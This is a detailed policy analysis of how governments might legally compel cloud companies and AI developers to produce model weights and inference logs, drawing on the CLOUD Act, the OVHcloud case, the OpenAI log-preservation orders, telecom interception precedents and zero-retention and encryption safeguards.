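| Harm of disclosure plus expected home penalties | $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Company's decision if ordered | Refuse | Comply |

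Secrecy changes both decisions, even when the model, the site and the penalties stay the same. Chip suppliers and investors can deter legal compulsion only to the extent that they would find out about it.

Now suppose the company expands its site, so that refusing would cost it $8 billion. With a 30% chance of exposure it would now comply, since $8 billion exceeds its expected loss of $7 billion from complying. The host still wouldn't ask, because its expected loss remains $6 billion. It would ask only if the larger site also gave it enough leverage over Washington to make Washington reluctant to retaliate, bringing the host's loss from exposure below $10 billion.

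These comparisons leave out a good deal. A government at war may care little about investment, and no company can assign a monetary value to an employee's imprisonment. The host also has to guess what the company will do.

The same method gives a different result for logs. Suppose they are worth $300 million to the host, which would lose $500 million if the order became public. Disclosure would cost the company $200 million, plus $500 million in penalties at home if its own government found out. With a 30% chance of exposure, the host expects to lose $150 million and gain $300 million, so it issues the order. The company expects to lose $350 million by complying and $6 billion by refusing, so it hands over the logs.

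## Which government can order which company to produce data

Canadian police cannot use a Canadian warrant to search a data centre in France, but a Canadian court may be able to order a company to retrieve the same data and hand it over in Canada. Host and home governments both use such orders, and they may serve them on different companies to get the same file.

### Territory, nationality and control

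Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its territory and over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The host government can therefore claim jurisdiction over nearly everything in a data centre. Under the nationality principle, a state also has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson and colleagues describe data centre operators as "jurisdictional hooks" because an American operator lets the US government claim jurisdiction over machines in Brazil or Japan.

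Authority over a company helps a government obtain data only if the company can get the data. Courts in many countries apply the test of possession, custody or control, under which a company must produce data that it holds or can obtain, wherever the data are stored. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to have a similar power over anyone in their territory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) quotes the treaty's explanatory report, which treats data abroad as under a company's control if the company can "freely control production" of it from inside the country giving the order. A cloud company whose engineers in Seattle can open a file in Singapore meets that test in the United States, but a sales office in Singapore that has no login to open the file might not meet it in Singapore. A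 cloud company may have to hand over a customer's file because the test does not depend on who owns the data.

### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013 a US judge approved a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin.

Microsoft and the government disputed where the search would take place, but not that Microsoft was subject to American law or that its American staff could copy the emails remotely. The government said the search would take place in the United States, where Microsoft would give the emails to investigators. Microsoft said it would take place in Ireland, and argued that Congress had not meant the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, to apply abroad. A federal appeals court agreed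 with Microsoft in July 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, other providers then began refusing to produce data from foreign servers, even when both the crime and the suspect were American. The ruling also stopped the department from obtaining such data on behalf of foreign police.

The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal but never ruled on it. President Trump signed the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018, which left the judges with nothing to decide (Daskal, 2018, *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0*). They closed the case on 17 April.

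The Department of Justice maintains that the CLOUD Act only clarified existing law. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, largely agrees, since the Act did not lower the standard that investigators must meet. But the Act was a real change for Microsoft and its foreign customers, because the appeals court had said that such warrants did not reach data stored in Dublin, and after March 2018 they did.

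### What the CLOUD Act requires

The U.S. *CLOUD Act* (2018) mainly amended the Stored Communications Act to require providers to preserve or disclose the contents of communications and customer records in their possession, custody or control. This applies whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

The rule binds services that let users send and receive messages, and services that sell storage or computer processing to the public. Email, telephone, social media and cloud companies all qualify. An online shop does not become a provider just because it has a website, so White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* is too broad in describing the rule as covering every company subject to US jurisdiction. A provider need not be American. A French cloud company that does enough business in the United States may also be subject to US courts.

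The Act did not create a new type of order. Investigators normally need a warrant to get the contents of an account, which requires a judge to find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a specific crime. Department of Justice policy is to ask a business customer for its own data before going to its cloud provider, if that is practical and would not compromise the investigation. Daskal wants Congress to make this policy law.

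A provider that receives a demand for contents has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow it because of a conflict with foreign law. To file this motion to quash, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a "US person" nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Such a government must have an agreement with the United States under the Act and give providers similar rights in its own courts. Only Britain and Australia have agreements, so an American cloud company served with a warrant for an Emirati ministry's files could not use this motion. It could still ask the court to take Emirati law into account under older rules.

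The agreements deal mainly with requests in the other direction, from foreign police to American providers. American law generally forbids these providers to give the contents of messages directly to foreign police. The police otherwise have to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* cites an average of ten months for successful requests. An executive agreement removes the prohibition, so British police can send a British order straight to a provider in California.

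The US Congress attached conditions to these agreements. Each order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The partner government may not intentionally target anyone in the United States, or a US person anywhere. "US person" includes citizens, permanent residents and any company incorporated in the United States. The partner government also may not collect information on behalf of the US government or a third country. The US government can declare that the agreement does not apply to any given order.

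Talks with the EU and Canada had stalled by March 2026, according to Daskal. In a letter about a Canadian surveillance bill, US Senator Ron Wyden described the Canadian talks as ongoing. He wanted American negotiators to use the talks to stop Canada from making American companies help spy on Americans.

### Does the Act cover model weights?

The CLOUD Act does not mention model weights, and no published ruling seems to have applied it to them. How well the Act's wording fits weights depends on whose they are and why the provider has them.

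A developer that keeps its own weights on its own servers may well be a provider of computer processing to the public because it offers a chatbot. If so, its users' conversations are the sort of material the Act was written to cover. But a warrant under the Act is very unlikely to reach the weights, because they are not a customer's communication and contain no record of any particular customer's account.

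A developer that rents machines from a cloud company is a customer, and the weights are a file it has uploaded. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* covers material that a provider holds for a customer solely to provide storage or processing. Weights on rented servers fit this description fairly well. So do the weights of a model that a bank has customised on a cloud service, because the law also covers material created by processing what a customer sent.

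A service such as AWS's Bedrock is a harder case, because the cloud company uses the developer's weights to serve other customers rather than only storing them. A court could decide that the weights fall outside the Stored Communications Act. That would not make them any safer, because the Act limits the government as well as helping it, and the weights would lose the protection of its warrant rules.

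Prosecutors could then use a grand jury subpoena, an order to produce documents for a criminal investigation. They do not have to show a judge probable cause first, although the recipient can ask a court to cancel an unreasonable demand. Prosecutors used such subpoenas to obtain foreign records long before the CLOUD Act. In the 1980s, American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $1.825 million for its delay in producing records from a Caribbean branch after prosecutors served a subpoena on its Miami office. Investigators could also get an ordinary search warrant for an American developer's premises. The developer almost certainly has a copy of its weights in the United States, so the US government would have little reason to pursue the copy abroad.

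Intelligence orders matter more for foreign developers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has to keep renewing, lets the US government target foreigners outside the United States. Under the 2024 version, the government can require help from most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. An American developer cannot be the target because it is a US person, but a French developer with weights on an American cloud has no such protection. It is unclear whether a file of weights would count as a communication.

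Each of these powers can be used only for a criminal investigation or foreign intelligence. Weights could be evidence if, for example, a developer had trained its model on stolen files. The U.S. Department of Justice denies using the Stored Communications Act to take foreign companies' trade secrets to benefit American companies. But this is a commitment about how the government uses that law, and the CLOUD Act contains no exception for trade secrets.

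### Could a partner state use an executive agreement?

Suppose British police used Britain's executive agreement with the United States to request an American developer's weights from an American cloud company. The developer is incorporated in the United States, so the police may not target it, even if the server is in London. They might instead target the developer's British subsidiary, which is not a US person under the Act's definition. But the Act forbids targeting a non-US person abroad to obtain information about a US person, and the parent's weights would presumably count as such information. If the police went ahead anyway, the US government could declare the agreement inapplicable to the order.

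An executive agreement is therefore a poor way to get an American developer's weights, and a poor defence against a host government. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that its only legal effect is to remove obstacles in one country's law to orders from the other. Both countries can still issue orders outside the agreement, and the ban on targeting Americans does not apply to those orders. If weights are not customer communications, the Stored Communications Act does not stop a cloud company from disclosing them, so Britain does not need an agreement to get past that Act. Other American laws, such as export controls, might still forbid the disclosure.

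Partner governments may also read a CLOUD Act agreement more broadly than Congress intended. According to Lawfare, Britain reportedly relied on its agreement, alongside its own surveillance law, when it demanded that Apple be able to produce users' encrypted cloud data. Under the Act, agreements may not oblige providers to be able to decrypt data. Daskal proposes an explicit ban on using the agreements to support such demands.

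### Canada's order against OVHcloud

Other countries besides the United States claim the power to order companies to produce data held abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 16 of them, including France and Ireland. In Canada, this claim has led to criminal charges against a European cloud company.

In April 2024 a Canadian court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give the police account information and metadata linked to four internet addresses. The data were in France, Britain and Australia. The police did not ask for message contents. The French parent objected that French law forbade it to answer foreign police directly, and the French government promised to speed up a request through official channels. OVHcloud had already preserved the data. In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies, as heise online's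 *Canadian Court* reported.

*What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, explains the judge's reasoning and argues against it. The judge found that the subsidiary had possession or control of the data, partly because it had once helped police get subscriber information for an address hosted in Germany. She also found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because OVHcloud runs data centres there and its website presents the group as one global business.

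The objection to the finding about the subsidiary is convincing because a subsidiary cannot instruct its parent. An earlier Quebec case about a bank was different because the court ordered the Canadian parent to produce a foreign subsidiary's records, and a parent can usually instruct its subsidiary. Court documents seen by heise online also indicate that OVHcloud's subsidiary has no technical access to the parent's data. The subsidiary's past help shows only that the parent was willing to cooperate on that occasion.

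The claim over the parent is harder to dismiss, and it does not depend on the subsidiary's access. The term "virtual presence" comes from a 2018 British Columbia decision concerning Craigslist, an American classified advertising site. According to the blog post, Craigslist had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud refused. But OVHcloud sells services in Canada and has data centres there, so its connection to the country is more than a website. Quebec's Superior Court has also ordered Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, to give Montreal police subscriber and location data, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*.

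OVHcloud applied for judicial review in October 2025. On 31 July 2026 it announced that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice, and that both would contest the charges (OVHcloud, 2026). The case concerns a small amount of account data, but the judge's reasoning about control would apply equally to inference logs, and a prosecutor could try to apply it to model weights.

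### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

*Unpacking the CLOUD Act* cites a European Commission finding that police in the EU sought data from providers outside their territory in over 55% of investigations. In response, the EU adopted the e-Evidence Regulation in 2023, and it has applied since 18 August 2026.

Under the regulation, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The order covers data the provider has already stored, wherever the data are held. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, and the fine for refusing can reach 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. An order for the contents of an account must be approved by a judge, and in most cases the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

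Providers from outside the EU that offer services there must appoint someone in the EU to receive these orders. A German judge could therefore send an American cloud company's Irish office an order for inference logs held in Abu Dhabi. The regulation clearly covers cloud storage, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot, because storing data has to be a defining part of the service. Weights in rented storage could count as content, but an order could demand them only as evidence in a criminal case. Investigators should normally go first to the business that decides how the data are used, so they would usually ask the developer before its cloud company.

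American law may forbid the provider to send message contents to Germany, and that conflict remains unless the EU and the United States reach an agreement. The regulation lets a provider raise the conflict and have a court review it.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

European governments have the same worry about American orders. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

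His answer separates what American law permits from what the US government is known to have done. Microsoft could not make the promise the senators wanted, because its American parent must obey a valid American warrant for data it controls. His assurance about the past is harder to check, because a judge can forbid a provider from telling its customer about a warrant.

Moving the data to a French data centre would not change this if Microsoft's American staff could still retrieve them. The concern also extends beyond the United States. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, Geist (2026) imagines Washington imposing the conditions for cloud companies in Canada's digital partnership with the EU. Canadian companies would then have to keep their data centres, data and staff inside the United States, out of the Canadian government's reach, to win sensitive government contracts.

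### One data centre and two governments

Suppose an American developer with no office in the host country sells its model there through an American cloud company. The cloud company's local subsidiary employs the engineers and runs the machines in a building owned by a local firm. The cloud company's headquarters can retrieve the weights and 30 days of inference logs. The developer has its own copy of the weights in the United States but cannot see the logs.

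| Company | Host government's order | US government's order |
|---|---|---|
| Local building owner | Lease, entry records and camera footage; entry to the building for a search | Probably nothing directly; Washington would have to ask the host for help |
| Cloud company's local subsidiary | Any logs and readable weights that its engineers can retrieve | Little directly, but an order to the parent can cover the same data |
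| Cloud company's American parent | Logs and weights, if the host's courts claim authority over foreign parents | Logs by warrant; weights by warrant or perhaps subpoena |
| American developer | Weights, if the host's courts treat sales in the country as presence | Weights by subpoena or search warrant |

The host government's best target is the local subsidiary. If the subsidiary's engineers can read the weights, it has possession or control by almost any definition. If only the American headquarters can retrieve them, the subsidiary can argue that it has nothing to produce. That argument might succeed under the Budapest Convention's definition, but the OVHcloud ruling suggests that a court could hold the subsidiary's past cooperation against it. *What digital sovereignty?* concludes that subsidiaries would now be wise to refuse informal help, which would slow routine police work.

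The host's courts might also claim authority to order the two American companies to produce data directly. The host would have difficulty enforcing such an order against the developer, which has no staff or property in the country, although it could block the developer's service. The cloud parent has more to lose, because the host can fine its subsidiary or prosecute the subsidiary's managers.

The location of the data centre makes little difference to the US government. It can get the weights from the developer in the US, and the logs of the host country's citizens from the cloud company's headquarters. If the cloud company removed its local engineers' access in order to protect the weights from the host country, the US government could still get the logs.

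If the developer is from the host country instead of the United States, its own government can order it to produce the weights at home. The US government has no direct authority over the developer, but the cloud company's American parent can still retrieve the weights, and with a warrant the US government could demand them as customer content. The host government then has to worry about a foreign order for its own company's model.

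## Telecom interception and demands for inference logs

Courts can order companies to produce data they already have. To obtain future communications, governments rely on lawful interception, in which a telecom company must give the state access to communications under legal authority. Many countries require telecom companies to build this access into their networks before they receive any particular order. No government is publicly known to have required the same of an AI developer, but inference logs contain much of what a wiretap would collect.

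### How interception works

In the United States, the duty to prepare comes from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994 because police feared that digital telephone exchanges would make wiretaps impossible. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications, pick out the data about each call, and deliver both to investigators at another location without the subscriber noticing. An employee of the carrier has to switch on any interception inside its premises. CALEA doesn't cover "information services", a category that probably includes chatbots. Carriers generally don't have to decrypt what their customers have encrypted themselves.

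Investigators in a criminal case then need an order. They must persuade a judge that there is probable cause and that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. The order lasts up to 30 days unless the judge extends it, and agents must try not to record conversations unrelated to the crime.

Finally, the carrier programs the order into its network and sends the results to the police. The European standards body ETSI has defined a handover with three separate channels, and equipment makers use it in many countries. The right-hand column of the table gives the closest equivalent for an AI service.

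| ETSI channel | What it carries for a telephone | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| HI1 | Instructions to start, change or stop an interception | The account to watch, and for how long |
| HI2 | Data about the call: numbers, times, approximate location | Account, time, internet address, model used |
| HI3 | The conversation | Prompts, uploaded files and answers |

Under this arrangement the company sees every order, so it can refuse a defective one and would notice if the number suddenly rose. Russia's interception system, SORM, removes that check. Russian operators must install equipment at their own expense that connects their networks to the FSB, the domestic security service. An FSB officer is supposed to have a court's authorisation but does not have to show it to the operator, and can start an interception from the FSB's own console. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015),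 the European Court of Human Rights found that the system violated the right to private life, partly because direct access made abuse easy.

Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report* (2014) covered 29 countries where the company operated. In a small number of them, about six according to press reports, the law gave agencies permanent, direct access to Vodafone's network, so the company received no demands that it could count or challenge. Vodafone did not name those countries because it feared for its staff there.

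A host government that used ordinary warrants would learn about particular users of an AI model, and the operator would know which ones. If the government instead had a direct link to the servers, it could read every conversation without the developer's knowledge, and its access would never appear in the developer's published figures.

### Four telecom cases

From about August 2004 to March 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of around 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007). A software upgrade had added interception functions to Vodafone Greece's Ericsson exchanges. Vodafone did not use these functions, so it did not monitor them, and it had not bought the separate management program, which would have recorded every tap. The intruders planted hidden code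 in the exchanges, switched on the functions and sent copies of the targets' calls to prepaid phones. Vodafone found out only because the code interfered with text messages.

American carriers did use and manage their interception systems, but hackers still got in. In October 2024 the press reported that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had stolen call records, compromised the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. A record of whom the police are watching is valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which can check it for its own agents. The US communications regulator, the FCC, responded in January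 2025 by ruling that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. An AI company that built a system for answering government orders would have to protect it at least as well as it protects users' conversations.

Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, had no interception system in India or the Gulf. Its phones sent encrypted messages through servers abroad, which local police could not easily reach. In August 2010 the UAE announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services from 11 October. Saudi Arabia and India made similar threats. Three days before its deadline the UAE dropped the plan, saying the services now complied with its rules, but neither side published the terms. In India, RIM opened a facility in Mumbai to help with interception, and by 2013 the government had a working method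 for intercepting consumer messages and email. It still could not read corporate email because RIM's business customers held the keys on their own servers. Under threat of losing a market, RIM had provided access to everything it could decrypt, apparently without a court order.

Telenor, majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. The new regime pressed Telenor to activate interception equipment. In September 2021, Telenor said that doing so would conflict with Norwegian and European sanctions and that it had to leave. It completed the sale of the business in March 2022 to Lebanon's M1 Group, which brought in a Myanmar company that campaigners linked to the military. The customers' call records went with the business, so leaving kept Telenor from operating the equipment but did not protect the people in those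 records. A developer that might have to leave a country quickly needs a way to delete weights and logs without relying on local staff or a buyer.

### What the logs contain and how long developers keep them

An inference log can contain the user's prompt, any attached files, the earlier conversation used as context, and the model's answer. It may also record the account, time, IP address and model version. If the model worked as an agent, the log may include the commands it ran and the documents it opened. A wiretap starts on the day of the order, but a chat history may go back years and include drafts the user never sent to anyone.

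One user's requests can help reveal a much larger operation. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI described how a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister and with editing status reports on other covert operations. From these requests and other evidence, OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. A host government with the logs of a foreign embassy or a rival's defence contractor could draw similar conclusions about their activities.

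OpenAI's chief operating officer described the company's retention periods in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The table compares them with the periods Anthropic and Google had published by late 2025.

| Service | How long the company normally keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
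| OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Not at all |
| Claude for consumers | Up to five years if the user allows training on them; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default; up to three years if human reviewers have seen them |

A business that sends requests through an API may also keep its own copies, which the developer does not control. OpenAI's retention periods have an exception for data the law requires it to keep, and in May 2025 a judge in New York made that exception apply to nearly every ordinary user.

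### The OpenAI log orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. Other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She changed her mind after OpenAI would not say whether it was keeping chats users had deleted, and the news organisations presented evidence that a significant number had been deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI from then on to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

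The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the ordinary API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because, as Lightcap explained, OpenAI had stored no data of theirs to preserve.

A dispute between American companies in an American court therefore suspended deletion for users in other countries too. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) later ended the general preservation duty, with the parties' agreement, as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, including those of users in India, Brazil and the UAE, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. This exemption did not cover accounts linked to news websites that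 the plaintiffs had named, wherever those accounts were.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times also demanded to see logs, initially of 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025 the plaintiffs were asking for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

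In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the demand to letting someone who sues Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its appeal on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he found three protections sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove personal details, and a court order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the data. He also held that a court does not have to choose the least burdensome method of disclosure.

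Stein's reasoning on privacy could matter in other cases. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 ruling about recordings of the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam's phone calls. Stein replied that those recordings came from secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. By that reasoning, a stored chat deserves less protection than a wiretapped call with the same content.

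Removing personal details was difficult. In their July 2026 request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI delivered a less redacted version in January 2026. Software can easily find names, but a description of someone's job, illness and home town may identify them just as well, and a tool that removes all such details is likely to remove much of the evidence too.

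In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI told the court that searching its logs would require a costly new system, when it had already removed the personal details from the 78 million and could search them. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some of them after the May 2025 order. These are one side's allegations, and the case is still open. In November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

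The 78 million logs are a warning for any company that relies on short retention periods, whatever the court decides about OpenAI's conduct. Developers copy conversations for research, testing and abuse detection, and a court can order a company to produce any copies that remain after it deletes the originals at 30 days.

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI also told the court that it does not have possession, custody or control of the Enterprise logs. If that is right, a government that wants a bank's conversations would have to demand them from the bank. The claim is easier to accept for a customer that holds its own encryption keys than for one whose logs OpenAI's engineers can open.

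OpenAI is not the only developer to have produced logs in a lawsuit. By its account, Anthropic agreed to hand over five million conversations in another case. In April 2026 OpenAI published a procedure for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, which suggests that it expects many more such requests.

None of this involved a host government, and American courts allow parties to demand far more from each other than courts in most countries do. But a prosecutor or regulator elsewhere could also first order a company to stop deleting logs, which seems harmless because nobody reads them yet, and later order it to hand over the logs it has kept.

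### Warrants and government requests

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had pasted in some of the results. The agents asked OpenAI for the records of the account behind the prompts, which were themselves harmless. Police can therefore use a distinctive prompt to identify an account without knowing the user's name.

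Requests for user data are becoming more common. OpenAI separates requests for account details, such as names and payment data, from requests for content, meaning users' prompts and the model's answers. The figures on these requests come from its half-yearly reports and, for 2026, its *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
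|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content and requests for account details each grew about elevenfold in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, as well as 146 of the 224 requests for account details and one of the ten emergency requests.

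Anthropic receives far fewer requests. It reported two content requests between July and December 2025 and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for account details and complied with seven. In seven further cases, governments asked it to preserve the data of 29 accounts in total while they obtained a legal order.

The numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they leave out a lot. US law lets companies report secret national security orders only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025 and Anthropic reported 0–99 for all of 2024, so either may have received none. The developer's figures would not include orders that a government serves on a cloud company, and one request could in principle cover many accounts.

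Neither company's half-yearly report breaks the requests down by country, so readers cannot tell how many came from outside the United States. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online services to count the orders they receive from each member state, which could provide some of the missing figures. As of December 2026, there is no well-documented public case of a foreign government compelling OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over conversations. OpenAI did give Canadian police information about the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, but it approached them on its own initiative.

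The companies expect foreign requests. According to OpenAI's (2026) policy for government requests, OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and an American company serves nearly everyone else. The Irish police need an order authorised by a judge. Other governments should normally go through the Irish or American authorities, but OpenAI reserves the right to answer a foreign order directly if it is valid in the issuing country and consistent with human rights norms and the law governing the relevant OpenAI company. Because American law restricts sending message contents to foreign police, the direct route is probably more useful for obtaining account details than message contents.

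A police force in Abu Dhabi that followed this policy would have to ask an American company for an Emirati user's chats, even if the logs were in a building a few kilometres away. It could avoid the policy by serving its order on the building's operator. OpenAI also promises to tell users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it, but the operator may have no direct relationship with those users.

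### Where the comparison with telephones breaks down

Inference logs resemble telephone calls in most of the ways that matter to an investigator. They contain a conversation, belong to an identifiable person, and divide neatly into content and metadata. A legislature could extend interception law to chatbots by changing little more than the definition of who must comply.

A telephone company carries conversations between other people and normally doesn't record them, but an AI company has to process each request in readable form to answer it, and often keeps the result. Keeping these logs works against users in the United States, where stored content is easier to obtain than a live conversation. Investigators who want a wiretap have to show that other methods have failed, but they don't have to show this to get a warrant for stored chats.

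Model weights don't fit interception law, because they are a stored asset with no subscriber or conversation, and they sit in one place for months. An interception order could capture them when the developer sends a new model to a foreign data centre, since the file crosses the host country's network. But the host country would get only an encrypted copy, and it would need a different legal power to obtain the key.

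Telecom law is useful for predicting what governments will want from inference logs, but it is a poor guide to how they might obtain model weights. The BlackBerry and Telenor cases are more useful than the statutes for that question because they involved threats to a company's business and staff, which governments can use to obtain any kind of asset.

### Training an imitation from the answers

Large sets of logs are also valuable to competitors because they contain pairs of prompts and answers that developers can use to train another model. In this process, called distillation, developers adjust the new model's weights until it gives similar answers to the same prompts. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a model called Alpaca. It cost less than $600 to make and seemed similar to the original on simple instructions.

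Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style but did little to close the gap in factual knowledge. Starting with a better base model helped more than adding examples. Imitation works better when the training examples concentrate on a particular skill and the new model is already strong. Anthropic evidently thinks imitation works well enough to matter. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

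A foreign data centre that handled 10 million requests a day and kept logs for 30 days would hold 300 million exchanges at any time, nearly 19 times as many as in Anthropic's accusation. Most would be ordinary questions and many would be near-duplicates, so the average exchange would be less useful for imitating the model than one a rival had designed for that purpose. A host government could also buy access and ask its own questions. Seized logs would be more valuable if they included the model's full reasoning, which developers often hide from customers to make imitation harder.

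Logs can't replace the weights, because anyone using them to imitate the model still needs a capable model of their own and the computers to train it. But a developer that guards its weights closely and treats its logs only as a privacy matter underestimates the logs' value to an imitator.

### Zero retention, encryption and orders about the future

The simplest protection is to keep less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of the New York case in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data. The exemption of zero-retention customers from the May 2025 order supports his point. Their conversations stayed out of the case because OpenAI had no stored copies to preserve.

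Keeping fewer logs, however, makes misuse harder to detect. OpenAI could describe the Chinese influence operation only because it could read what the user had asked. Anthropic requires logs from its Fable models to be kept for 30 days so that people can review them for misuse. The case for keeping records is stronger when a model has more dangerous abilities, but a host government could also learn more from those records.

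Zero retention protects only conversations from before an order is served. If police serve an order on 1 June for one user's requests over the next 30 days, a service that keeps logs for 30 days can give them about 60 days of conversation, half of it from before the order. A service with zero retention can still give them the 30 days after the order if it can be compelled to copy each request before discarding it.

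An American court has previously ordered a company that kept no visitor logs to start keeping them. In 2006 film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search site for pirated files with servers in the Netherlands. The next year a judge in California reasoned that visitors' data existed briefly in the servers' memory, and ordered the site to start saving it, though data already lost could not be recovered. TorrentSpy objected that Dutch privacy law forbade this, but lost. It then blocked American visitors instead of recording their data.

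US wiretap law also lets a judge order service providers to give technical help, even if CALEA does not cover them. In 2003, however, a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI could not make a company turn its in-car emergency system into a listening device, because the customer would have lost the emergency service while the FBI was listening. Copying requests sent to a chatbot would not interrupt the service, so the ruling would probably not help an AI company. Britain can go further and use a technical capability notice to require a company to build an interception function in advance. Australia has notices of the same name, but they cannot legally require an interception function.

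End-to-end encryption offers stronger protection. On a messaging app, the sender's phone encrypts the text and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company has no readable messages to hand over. A chatbot is harder to protect because the model has to process the unencrypted text. The usual solution is to use confidential computing, where the user's device encrypts the request so that only a sealed part of the server can decrypt it. An operator that copied the incoming traffic would collect only encrypted data. Apple has offered a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024.

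In 2020 a court in Cologne, Germany, ordered the encrypted email company Tutanota to build a function for monitoring a suspected blackmailer's mailbox. Tutanota normally encrypted ordinary emails as they arrived, and the new function copied them just before that step. Messages that the sender had already encrypted end to end remained unreadable, and ordering the company to copy more would not have changed that.

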